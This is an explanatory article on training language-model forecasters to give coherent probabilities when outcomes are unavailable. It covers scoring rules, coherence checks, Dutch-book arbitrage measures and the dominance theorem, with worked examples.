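# Training forecasters on probabilistic coherence when outcomes are unavailable

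## What forecasters are trained on, and what coherence would replace

Probabilistic forecasting means answering a question about an uncertain event with a probability. A weather service, for example, gives a 30% chance of rain. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. More recently, people have begun using large language models to forecast, and *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes systems built on these models as competitive with human experts.

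Researchers usually train a forecaster by comparing its probabilities with what happened. For some questions, the outcome will be known decades too late to train on, or never. One proposal for those questions is to train on probabilistic coherence, by rewarding the forecaster when its answers to related questions obey the laws of probability, which can be checked without knowing the true answers.

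### Training on outcomes

A forecasting question has a question date and a resolution date. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, give the example of whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft and return it from orbit by June 2024. The question date is 12 December 2023, and the forecaster may use only information known by then. The resolution date is 14 March 2024, when the outcome (yes) became known.

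Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) turned this into a training loop in *Future-as-Label*. They froze a news archive at a given date and generated yes-or-no questions about events whose outcome would be known later. The model being trained read only the earlier news and made four attempts at each question, each time reasoning in writing before giving a probability. A separate language model, which had access to the later news but not to the forecasts, looked up the outcome, and a formula scored each probability against it. The training algorithm then compared each attempt's score with the average of the four and adjusted the model to produce text like the better attempts more often. The score depended only on the final probability and the outcome, not on the reasoning. This feedback, over 5,120 questions, was enough for the trained model to outscore a related model with seven times as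 many parameters.

Outcomes are scarce, and some newer work tries to get more use out of each one. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the model forecast the same question on several dates before it resolves, which turns 1,028 events into 3,965 separate forecasting tasks.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score, one of the two most common scoring formulas, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecaster who gave 70% gets 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An answer of 50% always gets 0.25.

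The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The same 70% forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not, and higher (closer to zero) is better. The two scores differ most at the extremes. A 99% forecast for something that fails to happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. Its logarithmic score is −4.6, but scores on that scale can fall without limit, and a 100% forecast that turns out wrong scores minus infinity. Turtel and colleagues train on the logarithmic score and keep every probability between 0.1% and 99.9% for numerical stability.

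Both are proper scoring rules. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the outcome's true distribution, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can calculate the expected score for each possible report. The last column shows a score that looks just as natural, the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome.

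| Report, when the belief is 70% | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) | Expected unsquared distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.30 |

Under the first two scores, the forecaster does best by reporting its true belief. Under the unsquared distance, it does best by rounding its 70% up to certainty, and a model trained on that score would learn to do so. For the Brier score, if the belief is q and the report is p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p = q, and the second is the uncertainty in the event itself, which the forecaster can't control. The theory took shape in the 1970s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation*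 (2025), with applications in meteorology, economics and psychology.

Even with a proper score, a model can learn to misreport its probabilities if the training algorithm rescales the scores before the update. The standard version of the algorithm divides each attempt's advantage over its group by the spread of scores in that group. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the Brier score with this division, and 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. Ye and colleagues later showed that this happens because the division can weight the possible outcomes differently, so the model learns to report a shifted probability instead of the one its evidence supports.

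### Calibration and informativeness

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. This is easy to achieve. If it rains on 30% of days in some town, a forecaster that announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

A forecaster that always states the base rate of rain can be calibrated, but it lacks informativeness, the degree to which its probabilities separate wet days from dry ones. Suppose a second forecaster says 50% on half of the days and 10% on the other half, and the rain follows those frequencies. The second forecaster is also calibrated, but its average Brier score is 0.17, against 0.21 for the first (lower is better). *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) compares two calibrated forecasters at opposite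 extremes of informativeness, one with a Brier score of 0 and the other with a score of 1/4.

The Brier score splits exactly into a part for calibration and a part for informativeness (called "refinement" or "sharpness" in the older literature). If an event happens on 30% of days, a forecaster that always says 30% has a calibration part of 0 and a refinement part of 0.21. If it always said 40%, its calibration part would be (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01 and its total 0.22. Outcome-based training with the Brier score therefore rewards both qualities, and a model can't earn its full reward by predicting the base rate when it has better information.

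### Questions without outcomes

All of this training needs a known outcome. Take two statements about an international treaty now under negotiation: A, "the treaty is signed by 2040", and B, "the treaty is signed by 2050". If the treaty isn't signed by 2050, a trainer can't score the forecast on B until the end of that year, when the model that made it will be long out of use.

Early resolutions don't solve this problem, because questions of this form can resolve yes before the deadline but can't resolve no until it passes. A signing in 2031, for example, would settle both statements that year. If a trainer collected only the questions that had settled early, every answer would be yes. Turtel and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem on a smaller scale and restricted their test set to questions whose original closing date had already passed.

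Old long-range questions are no substitute either, because a current language model's training text already contains the answers, as it would for a question from 2000 about the world in 2020. Turtel and colleagues therefore train only on events that resolved after the model's training text ends, and their forecasts reach from days to several weeks ahead. In practice, the longest horizon a trainer can cleanly score is about the time elapsed since that text ends. Lee and colleagues count this problem among the field's main difficulties and suggest some ways around it, such as using past events that the model recalls poorly.

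A conditional question can also fail because its condition is never met. "If the treaty is signed by 2040, will it still be in force in 2060?" gets an answer only if the treaty is signed by then. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) allows such a question to resolve to yes, no or "None", where "None" means the condition was not met. A forecast on a question that resolves to "None" earns no score. Decision-makers often care about these questions, because choosing a policy means comparing what would follow from each option, and only one option gets tried.

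Other questions will never be settled, such as whether a treaty would have been signed earlier if one round of talks had not collapsed, or whether a particular news source was careful or just happened to be right. The second question is close to an example in *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), which studies whether language models reason consistently about hidden causes. The paper starts from Scientist AI, a design from the organisation LawZero in which a model assigns probabilities to possible explanations of the evidence as well as to events. An explanation usually has no resolution date, so part of the design's training objective penalises probabilities that conflict with one another.

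### What coherence means

Suppose a forecaster, asked in two separate conversations, gives a 40% probability that a treaty will be signed and a 70% probability that it won't. Exactly one of the two must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%. We can detect this error before anyone knows whether the treaty will be signed. Yuan and colleagues observe that people typically query forecasting systems one question at a time, with no step that compares the answers, and that the systems often violate even rules this basic.

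The rule for complements is a special case of the rule for partitions. If a list of events covers every possibility without overlap, their probabilities must add up to 100%. For example, the treaty could be signed by 2040, signed between 2041 and 2050, or not signed by 2050.

If one event implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. For example, a treaty signed by 2040 is also signed by 2050. A forecaster that gave a 40% chance of signing by 2040 and 35% by 2050 would break this rule, although each number might look reasonable alone.

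Conditional probabilities constrain the answers more tightly. Since A can only happen if B does, the probability of A must equal the probability of B times the probability of A given B. If B is at 50% and A given B is at 80%, A has to be 40%. A forecaster can also split a question into cases. Suppose C, "the talks resume by 2030", has a probability of 50%, and the forecaster gives A a 60% chance if C happens and 10% if it does not. Then A should be 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%, so a direct answer of 40% is inconsistent by five points. This rule is the law of total probability, the one that Potash tests. Paleka and colleagues use ten rules in all, including several for "and" and "or".

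Checking rules one by one can miss something. Give three candidates for a single post 40% each. Any two of them add up to 80%, which is allowed, but the three together make 120%. The full definition of coherence therefore looks at the whole group of answers at once: a set of probabilities is coherent if some single probability distribution could have produced all of them. (Many papers call this consistency.) Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, make it concrete by listing the finest outcomes that the questions distinguish, which they call atoms. The questions about A, B and not-A have three atoms:

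- signed by 2040, with probability x
- signed between 2041 and 2050, with probability y
- not signed by 2050, with probability z

The three numbers can't be negative and must sum to 1. The probability of each statement is a sum of one or more of them: x for A, x + y for B, and y + z for not-A. The coherent set contains every list of answers that these sums can produce. Here that means any probabilities for A and B with A's no larger than B's, plus 1 minus A's probability for not-A. The forecaster that gave 40% for A and 70% for not-A would need x = 0.4 and y + z = 0.7, which add up to 1.1, so its answers lie outside the coherent set whatever it says about B. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that answers lie outside the set exactly when someone could place bets at the stated probabilities that make money whatever happens, which is called a Dutch book.

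The definition of coherence doesn't depend on outcomes, so forecasts can be checked before the questions resolve. Andrews and Sarkar could apply it to forecasts of stock returns two, five and ten years away, and in 2024 Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028.

### The proposal

A trainer can penalise incoherent forecasts without waiting for outcomes, because the incoherence is visible as soon as the model answers. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes the idea in general terms. The trainer writes a group of events with specific logical relations, asks the model for the probability of each, and uses the size of any violation of those relations as a penalty. Unlike in the loop that Turtel and colleagues run, no one looks up an outcome, and the score depends only on how consistent the model's answers are with one another. The supply of training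 questions then has no natural limit, and questions about 2050 are as usable as questions about next week. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar but broader case about language models as a whole, arguing that many failures appear only when one compares answers to related inputs.

Andrews presents the penalty as a complement to other training signals, and Pres and colleagues keep a loss on known answers alongside it. The strong version of the proposal drops those other signals and rewards coherence instead of accuracy, at least on questions where accuracy can't be measured.

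Training on coherence rests on two claims. The first is that coherence is necessary for accuracy, because the true probabilities obey the laws of probability and a forecaster whose answers break those laws can't be right about all of them. The second is that coherence is sufficient, so training a forecaster until its answers no longer conflict would also make it accurate. Our treaty forecaster could remove its conflict by moving to 40% and 60%, or to 30% and 70%. Both pairs earn the full coherence reward, but by 2041 one of them will have the better Brier score.

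## Measuring incoherence without knowing outcomes

To reward coherence, a trainer must first measure how incoherent a group of answers is. This requires a group of questions with known logical relations, the forecaster's separate answer to each, and a formula that measures how much the answers conflict. Paleka and colleagues built such a procedure for questions about real events. Andrews and Sarkar built one for stock returns that tests every answer against all the others at once.

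### From one question to a group

Paleka and colleagues took base questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, from news articles and, for questions about 2028, from a language model. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote the related questions. One base question yields a negation or a paraphrase, and two base questions, P and Q, also yield "P and Q", "P or Q" and conditional questions such as "if P happens, will Q?".

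Pairing questions at random would produce strange ones, such as the paper's example about SpaceX's value given the growth of Sri Lanka's rice production. To avoid this, a language model rates 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance, and only the 200 highest-rated for each check remain. Another model call rejects any finished group whose relations don't hold, for example one whose supposed negation has resolution criteria that aren't the opposite of the original's. The forecaster then receives every question in a separate query, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another.

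There are ten checks. In the table, the letters in the last column stand for the probabilities that the forecaster gives to those events.

| Check | Questions in the group | Condition on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P; not P | P + (not P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P; Q, which is P in other words | P = Q |
| Consequence | P; Q, which P implies | P ≤ Q |
| AndOr | P; Q; P and Q; P or Q | P + Q = (P and Q) + (P or Q) |
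| And | P; Q; P and Q | (P and Q) is at most the smaller of P and Q, and at least P + Q − 1 |
| Or | P; Q; P or Q | (P or Q) is at least the larger of P and Q, and at most P + Q |
| But | P; Q but not P; P or Q | P + (Q but not P) = (P or Q) |
| Cond | P; Q given P; P and Q | P × (Q given P) = (P and Q) |
| CondCond | P; Q given P; R given P and Q; all three | P × (Q given P) × (R given P and Q) = (all three) |
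| ExpEvidence | P; Q; P given Q; P given not Q | P = (P given Q) × Q + (P given not Q) × (1 − Q) |

ExpEvidence is the law of total probability. In one of its groups, P is the global space industry earning over $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and Q is the Democratic Party winning the US House in the 2026 midterms.

### Two sizes for a violation

A forecaster that gives a candidate a 48% chance in one run and 50% in the next breaks the paraphrase rule, but the violation is too small to justify discarding the forecaster. Paleka and colleagues therefore use two metrics that grow with the size of the violation, and they count a check as failed only when a metric exceeds a threshold.

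The arbitrage metric treats the answers as market prices. A trader who moves an event's price from p to p′ earns the change in the logarithmic score: ln p′ − ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. If the prices conflict, the trader can change them in a way that earns a profit in every possible outcome. The metric is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

The forecaster described earlier gave 40% for a treaty being signed by 2040 and 70% for it not being signed. The trader's best move is to bring these prices to 34.8% and 65.2%. If the treaty is signed, the trader loses 0.138 on the first question and gains 0.149 on the second. If it isn't, the trader gains 0.083 on the first and loses 0.072 on the second. The profit is about 0.011 either way. For a question answered with a and its negation answered with n, the profit is −2 ln(√(a(1 − n)) + √((1 − a)n)).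 Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed at a profit of 0.01, which is roughly the value for answers of 50% and 60%, so the treaty forecaster fails. On a conditional question whose condition is never met, the trader neither gains nor loses.

The frequentist metric compares the violation with the sampling noise of a hypothetical forecaster, which runs an ideal simulation of the world 400 times for each question and reports the share of runs in which the event occurs. Because of chance, this forecaster's answers for signing and not signing usually wouldn't add up to exactly 100%. Around answers of 40% and 70%, the standard deviation of the sum is about 3.4 percentage points, so an excess of 10 points is about three standard deviations. The threshold is 2.58 standard deviations, which chance would exceed about 1% of the time. The choice of 400 runs sets how strict the test is and doesn't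 estimate the noise of any real model.

Both metrics give more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. Answers of 50% and 60% to a question and its negation miss the required sum of 100% by 10 points, as do answers of 89% and 1%, but the arbitrage metric is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. The thresholds still miss some serious conflicts. A forecaster that gave the same catastrophe a probability of 1% in one wording and 0.1% in another would pass both tests, although the tenfold difference would matter a lot to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

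The models that Paleka and colleagues tested in 2024 often failed the checks. On questions from the forecasting platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, failed the negation check in 58% of groups by the arbitrage metric. On the questions that resolve in 2028, GPT-4o, also reasoning first, failed negation in 49% of groups, Cond in 66% and Consequence in only 7%. Consequence is easier to pass because it tests an inequality, which a wide range of answers can satisfy, while the other two test equalities. The low figure therefore doesn't mean the model had mastered implication.

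### Dutch books as a linear program

Each of these checks covers two to four answers. Andrews and Sarkar measure the incoherence of a whole group of answers at once, using de Finetti's theorem that answers are coherent exactly when they allow no Dutch book.

One direction of the theorem, that coherent answers never allow a Dutch book, is easy to prove. If a single probability distribution produces all the stated probabilities, then every bet at those prices, and every combination of those bets, has an expected profit of zero under that distribution. A combination that made money in every outcome would have a positive expected profit, so none exists. The other direction, that incoherent answers always allow a Dutch book, follows from the calculation below.

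A bet with stake b on an event that the forecaster prices at p costs b × p and pays b if the event happens. A negative stake is a bet against the event. The trader chooses a stake for every event in the group, adds up the payoffs in each atom, and looks at the atom with the lowest total. The arbitrage profit is the highest value that the trader can give to this lowest total:

arbitrage profit = max over stakes b, min over atoms j, of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

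Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if the event happens in atom j and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is a linear program, a type of optimisation that standard software solves exactly.

The last condition limits the total stake to one unit. Without it, the trader could keep doubling the bets, so any Dutch book would yield unlimited profit. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which tests language models as Bayesian reasoners, therefore uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test. Paleka and colleagues instead avoid the problem by using market prices that move against the trader as trading continues.

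For the treaty, the trader bets half a unit against signing and half a unit against not signing, which is the same as selling two tickets that each pay 0.5. The trader collects 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55 and pays out 0.5 on whichever ticket wins, for a guaranteed profit of 0.05 per unit staked.

### Why the profit is a distance

The coherent answers closest to 40% and 70% are 35% and 65%, each 5 points lower. No coherent pair is closer, because the original answers add up to 110% and at least one of them has to fall by at least 5 points. The guaranteed profit was also 0.05. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the distance to the closest coherent answers always equals the guaranteed profit if we measure the distance between two lists of answers by the largest difference on any single answer.

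The guaranteed profit can't be larger than the distance. Suppose a coherent list differs from the forecaster's answers by at most d on every event. The trader can't guarantee any profit at the coherent prices. The forecaster's prices are better for the trader by at most d per unit of stake, and the total stake is one unit, so the guaranteed profit is at most d.

We can show that the profit is also no smaller by using a game in which the trader chooses the stakes, an opponent chooses a probability distribution over the atoms, and the trader receives the expected payoff. The opponent wants to keep this payoff low but gains nothing from mixing several atoms, because an average is never below its lowest member. The game therefore has the same value as the original problem.

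When the opponent chooses a distribution first, the trader sees the coherent list of probabilities it produces and puts the whole stake on the event where that list differs most from the forecaster's answers, earning exactly that difference. The opponent therefore chooses the coherent list that minimizes this maximum difference, and the minimum is the distance from the forecaster's answers to the coherent set.

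In the original problem, the trader chooses first. By the minimax theorem, the order makes no difference, because the payoff is linear in each player's choice and both players choose from closed, bounded and convex sets. Incoherent answers lie at a positive distance from the coherent set, so a trader can guarantee a profit, which also completes the proof of de Finetti's theorem. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a similar short proof and credits the result to earlier work on measures of incoherence.

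We can therefore read an arbitrage profit in percentage points. A profit of 0.05 means that at least one answer must move by at least 5 points for the group to be coherent. It doesn't show how many other answers are off. If the treaty forecaster also gives only 20% for signing by 2050, the profit rises to 0.10, because signing by 2040 can't be more likely than signing by 2050. The profit would still be 0.10 if the forecaster corrected its 70% for not signing to 60%. The profit also doesn't depend on where the answers fall on the probability scale, so answers of 89% and 1% for an event and its negation score 0.05, just as 50% and 60% do.

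### Local checks and global coherence

The three candidates at 40% each passed every pairwise check but were incoherent together. The conflict can be harder to spot when a hypothesis links the events. Finger's *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) describes a doctor who believes that a disease appears only in patients with at least two of three genes, and who finds each gene in 60% of the patients. The hypothesis implies that every patient has at least one of any two genes. Two genes at 60% each can cover every patient if 20% have both, so each pair passes the check. But the three frequencies together contradict the hypothesis. If every patient had at least two genes, the average number per patient would be at least 2, while three times 60% gives only 1.8.

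A forecaster that fails a local check is thus incoherent, but one that passes every local check may still be incoherent. Dragonevskiy arranges the checks as a sequence of traders, each allowed to combine more answers than the last. The guaranteed profit never decreases along the sequence, and it reaches the full arbitrage profit when the trader may combine all the answers in the group.

Checking all the questions together soon takes too much computation, because n yes-or-no questions can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of answers, or atoms. Ten questions have at most 1,024 atoms, while thirty can have more than a billion. Deciding whether a list of probabilities is coherent is an NP-complete problem, which means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Finger explains why checking is quick. If k probabilities are coherent, some distribution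 over at most k + 1 atoms reproduces them all, and anyone who has that distribution can check it with simple sums. Finding it is at least as hard as deciding whether a set of logical statements can all be true, which is the special case where every probability is 100%. Practical algorithms add atoms only as they need them, but they still face the same worst case. Checks that each cover a fixed number of questions remain fast even when the full list is long.

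A trainer can avoid the problem by designing the questions. Andrews suggests writing a small set of atoms first and defining every event as a union of them, so that the program stays small. This works for a chosen group of questions, but no one can do it for all the questions users might ask a forecaster.

### How incoherent current models are

Andrews and Sarkar applied this design to stock returns. They drew 100 stock-days (a stock on a particular date) from August to December 2025 and showed the model the previous 60 daily returns, without naming the company. They divided the next day's possible returns into four bins: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a rise of less than one standard deviation, and a larger rise. Four bins can form 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. The model gave a probability for each event in a separate session, to four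 decimal places.

In one particularly incoherent set of answers, the model gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to "a small fall or a small rise". The last number should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two. A trader who uses these probabilities as prices, buying a third of a unit of each of the first two events and selling a third of a unit of the combined event, makes 0.011 whatever the stock does.

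Across fifteen models, the average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002067 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. These profits correspond to distances of 0.2 and 20 percentage points, so at least one of the Mistral model's 14 answers typically had to move by about 20 points for the set to become coherent. Even the most coherent model had a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, and rounding could explain at most 0.00005. Accuracy varied much less, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

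Andrews and Sarkar ran their further experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B. When they asked about two stocks on the same day and added joint events, such as both stocks falling sharply, the average profit more than doubled, rising by 0.00244. Some of this could come from the larger number of events, since adding events to a group can never lower the profit. They therefore compared groups of equal size, each with the four bins for one stock and four joint events. In the "linked" groups, the joint events together made up one of the bins, so their probabilities had to add up to that bin's probability. In the "dispersed" groups, each joint event belonged to a different bin, so no such sum applied. The logical connections themselves added incoherence, since the profit was 0.00097 higher in the linked groups, and 0.0021 higher in a similar test with two days instead of two stocks.

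The researchers also added short notes from the person asking that had nothing to do with the stock, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way". Most of the seven notes they tried made the answers significantly less coherent. The largest effects, up to about ten times the baseline, came from a note of optimism and from a user's uninformed gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The gut feeling may have had such a large effect because the same note accompanied every question, so it could pull both an event and its complement towards 70%. Answers also became less coherent when the model was given useful information, namely the company's name and a news headline.

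Random variation explains little of this, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. But when the model received all 14 events in one query, the incoherence fell almost to zero, about the level that rounding would produce. The model can evidently make a list of numbers add up when it is given the whole list. This doesn't help a user who asks only one question, and a test with all the questions in one query would miss the incoherence such users encounter.

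Andrews and Sarkar also asked about single-day returns two, five and ten years after each date, and the average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. These are between three and four times the next-day figure, but the long-range prompt differed in other ways too, including an instruction to assume that the stock would still be listed. The incoherence didn't grow between two years and ten, but a forecaster can use much the same distribution for a single day's return at any distance. The experiment doesn't test whether models stay as coherent on questions that depend on a long chain of events, such as one about a treaty in 2050.

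### What the measure misses

Every measurement assumes that the stated relations between the questions are correct. If GPT-4o writes a faulty negation, a coherent forecaster looks incoherent. Small differences in the resolution criteria are enough to cause this. An example question in Paleka and colleagues' paper is titled "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?", but its criteria count a landing up to 31 December 2030. A related question based on the title would cover one year less than one based on the criteria, so a good forecaster should give them different probabilities. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that writing correct criteria for combined events isn't straightforward and that only the newest models of the time could do it. Andrews and Sarkar avoid the problem by building their events from numerical bins, but few real questions have that structure.

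A perfect score also shows only that the forecasts for events in the group are coherent. A forecaster that gives 40% to signing by 2040 and 60% to not signing by then has an arbitrage profit of zero, even if it would give only 35% to signing by 2050. That conflict can be detected only by asking about 2050 as well.

Changes of wording cause a subtler problem. The linear program has one price for each event, so it can't represent a forecaster whose answer depends on how the question is phrased. *From Prompts to Posteriors* uses the term extensionality for giving the same answer to every phrasing, and tests it separately as a precondition for coherence. It often fails. Dragonevskiy tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that their answers were already close to coherent within a single question format, but bets across formats and on negations could guarantee a profit of up to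 0.15 per unit staked. For two wordings of the same question, a profit of 0.15 means a gap of 30 points. An experiment that uses one template for all its questions would miss that gap.

Adding paraphrases to the group helps, but someone has to decide which versions of a question should get the same answer. Dragonevskiy would require agreement only across wordings that the model's deployer has declared equivalent. Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

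## How much accuracy the removal of incoherence guarantees

A trainer who rewards coherence expects more accurate forecasts. The main theoretical argument for this is the dominance theorem, a result about proper scoring rules. For every incoherent set of answers, some coherent set scores better whatever happens, and anyone can calculate it without knowing the outcomes. The proof also shows the size of the guaranteed improvement, which is often tiny.

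### The dominance theorem

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give an example with two events, E and F, where E implies F. For instance, E could be the signing of a treaty by 2040 and F its signing by 2050. One forecaster gives 60% to E and 90% to F, which is coherent. Another gives 95% to E and 55% to F, which is incoherent. The table shows the sum of each forecaster's two squared errors.

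| Outcome | 60% for E, 90% for F | 95% for E, 55% for F |
|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 0.17 | 0.205 |
| Only F happens | 0.37 | 1.105 |
| Neither happens | 1.17 | 1.205 |

The coherent forecaster has the lower total in every row. One set of answers dominates another when it scores better in every possible outcome. Predd and colleagues prove that every incoherent set of answers is dominated by some coherent set, and that nothing dominates a coherent set.

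The theorem assumes that the group of questions is finite, that the trainer scores each answer with a strictly proper scoring rule and adds up the scores, and that the score changes continuously with the stated probability. The Brier score and the logarithmic score both meet the requirements for the scoring rule.

De Finetti had already proved the result for the Brier score. *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) explains that he gave two definitions of coherence and showed that they are equivalent. The first requires that no one can make a Dutch book against the forecaster, and the second that no rival forecast is sure to have a lower Brier score. So whenever a trader can make a certain profit against a forecaster, some rival forecast is certain to be more accurate. The paper also shows that the two definitions are not always equivalent for infinitely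 many forecasts, but a training batch is always finite.

### Why the nearest coherent answers score better

For the Brier score, the proof is geometric. The answers to a question and its negation can be plotted as a point in a square. The perfect answers are (1, 0) if the event happens and (0, 1) if it doesn't, which are opposite corners of the square. Coherent answers add up to 1, so they form the diagonal between these two corners.

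A forecaster's answers to n questions are a point in an n-dimensional cube, and each possible outcome is a corner of the cube. Every coherent set of answers is an average of those corners, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. The coherent points therefore form a convex set, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The summed Brier score is the squared distance from the forecaster's point to the corner for the actual outcome.

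Let p be an incoherent set of answers, c the coherent set closest to p, and w any possible outcome. Replacing p with c is called projection. The angle at c between the directions to p and w is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from c towards w would give a set of answers that is still coherent but closer to p, which is impossible because c is the closest.

In a triangle with a right angle at c, Pythagoras' theorem makes the squared distance from p to w equal to the sum of the squares of the other two sides. With a wider angle, the distance from p to w is even longer. This gives the projection inequality:

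Σ(cᵢ − wᵢ)² ≤ Σ(pᵢ − wᵢ)² − Σ(pᵢ − cᵢ)²

The left side is the summed Brier score after the projection. It is at most the old score minus the squared distance the answers moved. Since the projection always moves an incoherent forecaster's answers, the forecaster's score improves in every outcome.

The other half of the theorem says that no other set of answers scores at least as well as a coherent set in every outcome. This follows directly from the definition of a strictly proper rule. A coherent set of answers comes from some probability distribution over the outcomes, and under that distribution it has a better expected score than any other set. A set that scored at least as well in every outcome would have an expected score at least as good, which contradicts this.

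No other change to the answers guarantees a larger improvement than projection does. If outcomes follow a distribution that produces c, the expected improvement from replacing p with any answers r is the squared distance from p to c minus the squared distance from r to c. The improvement in the worst outcome can't exceed this average, so it is at most the squared distance from p to c, and only c reaches that bound.

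For other scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace the squared distance with a Bregman divergence, which is the expected score a forecaster loses by reporting one probability when another is true. The same inequality then holds, though the proof needs some extra work for scores that can be infinite.

Dragonevskiy points out that the geometric argument works for any closed convex set that contains all the possible outcomes, including the set of answers that pass a chosen list of local checks. This is useful because full coherence is so hard to check for large groups. A trainer who can enforce only some of the rules still gets a guaranteed improvement from moving to the closest answers that obey them.

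### What the guarantee is worth

Projection moves the treaty forecaster's probabilities from 40% for signing and 70% for not signing to 35% and 65%. If the treaty is signed, the summed Brier score falls from 0.6² + 0.7² = 0.850 to 0.65² + 0.65² = 0.845. If it isn't, the score falls from 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.250 to 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245. The improvement is 0.005 either way, which equals the squared distance the probabilities moved, 0.05² + 0.05².

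Suppose another forecaster has studied the negotiations and gives 90% to signing and 10% to not signing. If the treaty is signed, its summed score is 0.020, which is 0.825 better than the projected forecast's score, or 165 times the guaranteed improvement. If the treaty isn't signed, its score is 1.620, far worse than the original forecast's. A forecaster can expect to gain from such a move only if it has good reasons to think the treaty will be signed. Projection uses no information about the treaty, which is why it is safe but gains little.

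The guarantee also covers only the total error for the group, so an individual answer can get worse. Suppose A implies B, and a forecaster gives 60% to A and 40% to B. The nearest coherent answers are 50% for each. If both events happen, the squared error on A rises from 0.16 to 0.25, while the error on B falls from 0.36 to 0.25, so the total falls from 0.52 to 0.50.

The improvement in this example can also be larger than the minimum. If B happens without A, both answers were on the wrong side of 50%, and the total falls from 0.72 to 0.50. This improvement of 0.22 is eleven times the guaranteed amount, the squared distance moved, which is 0.02.

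The theorem doesn't guarantee more right answers either, if a forecast of 51% counts as a yes. When Dragonevskiy projected a real model's answers, this kind of accuracy rose on some types of question and fell on others.

### Which errors projection removes

So far we have compared answers with outcomes. Comparing them with the true probabilities instead helps show where the improvement comes from. A forecaster's answer affects its expected Brier score only through the squared distance between that answer and the true probability, so we only need to know how projection changes that distance.

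Suppose the true probability of signing by 2040 is 60%. The treaty forecaster is then 20 points too low on signing and 30 points too high on not signing. We can split these errors into two parts:

- an incoherent part, +5 points on both answers, which makes them add up to 110%
- a coherent part, −25 points on signing and +25 on not signing, which leaves the sum unchanged

The squared errors split in the same way, because the two parts are perpendicular. The total of 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.130 consists of 0.005 for the incoherent part and 0.125 for the coherent part. Projection removes only the incoherent part, which is less than 4% of the total. The forecaster still gives the treaty a low probability of being signed.

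Statisticians use the same split in forecast reconciliation, where they adjust separate forecasts of regional and national sales, for example, so that the regional figures sum to the national one. *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) separates the squared error of the original forecasts into the squared error left after the adjustment and the squared size of the adjustment. *Nonlinear reconciliation* (2025) cites a theorem by Panagiotelis and colleagues that orthogonal projection reduces the overall error across such a hierarchy when the constraints are linear.

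The share of the error that projection removes depends on how the errors on different answers are related. In the simplest case, each answer equals the true probability plus random noise that has variance σ² on every question and is uncorrelated across questions. The expected squared error over n questions is then nσ². This noise has the same variance, σ², along every direction in the n-dimensional space of answers. If k independent equations link the answers, projection removes the error along k perpendicular directions, which is kσ² on average, or k/n of the total.

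| Group of questions | Questions (n) | Independent equations (k) | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event that implies another | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Four bins that cover every possibility | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| An event and its negation | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
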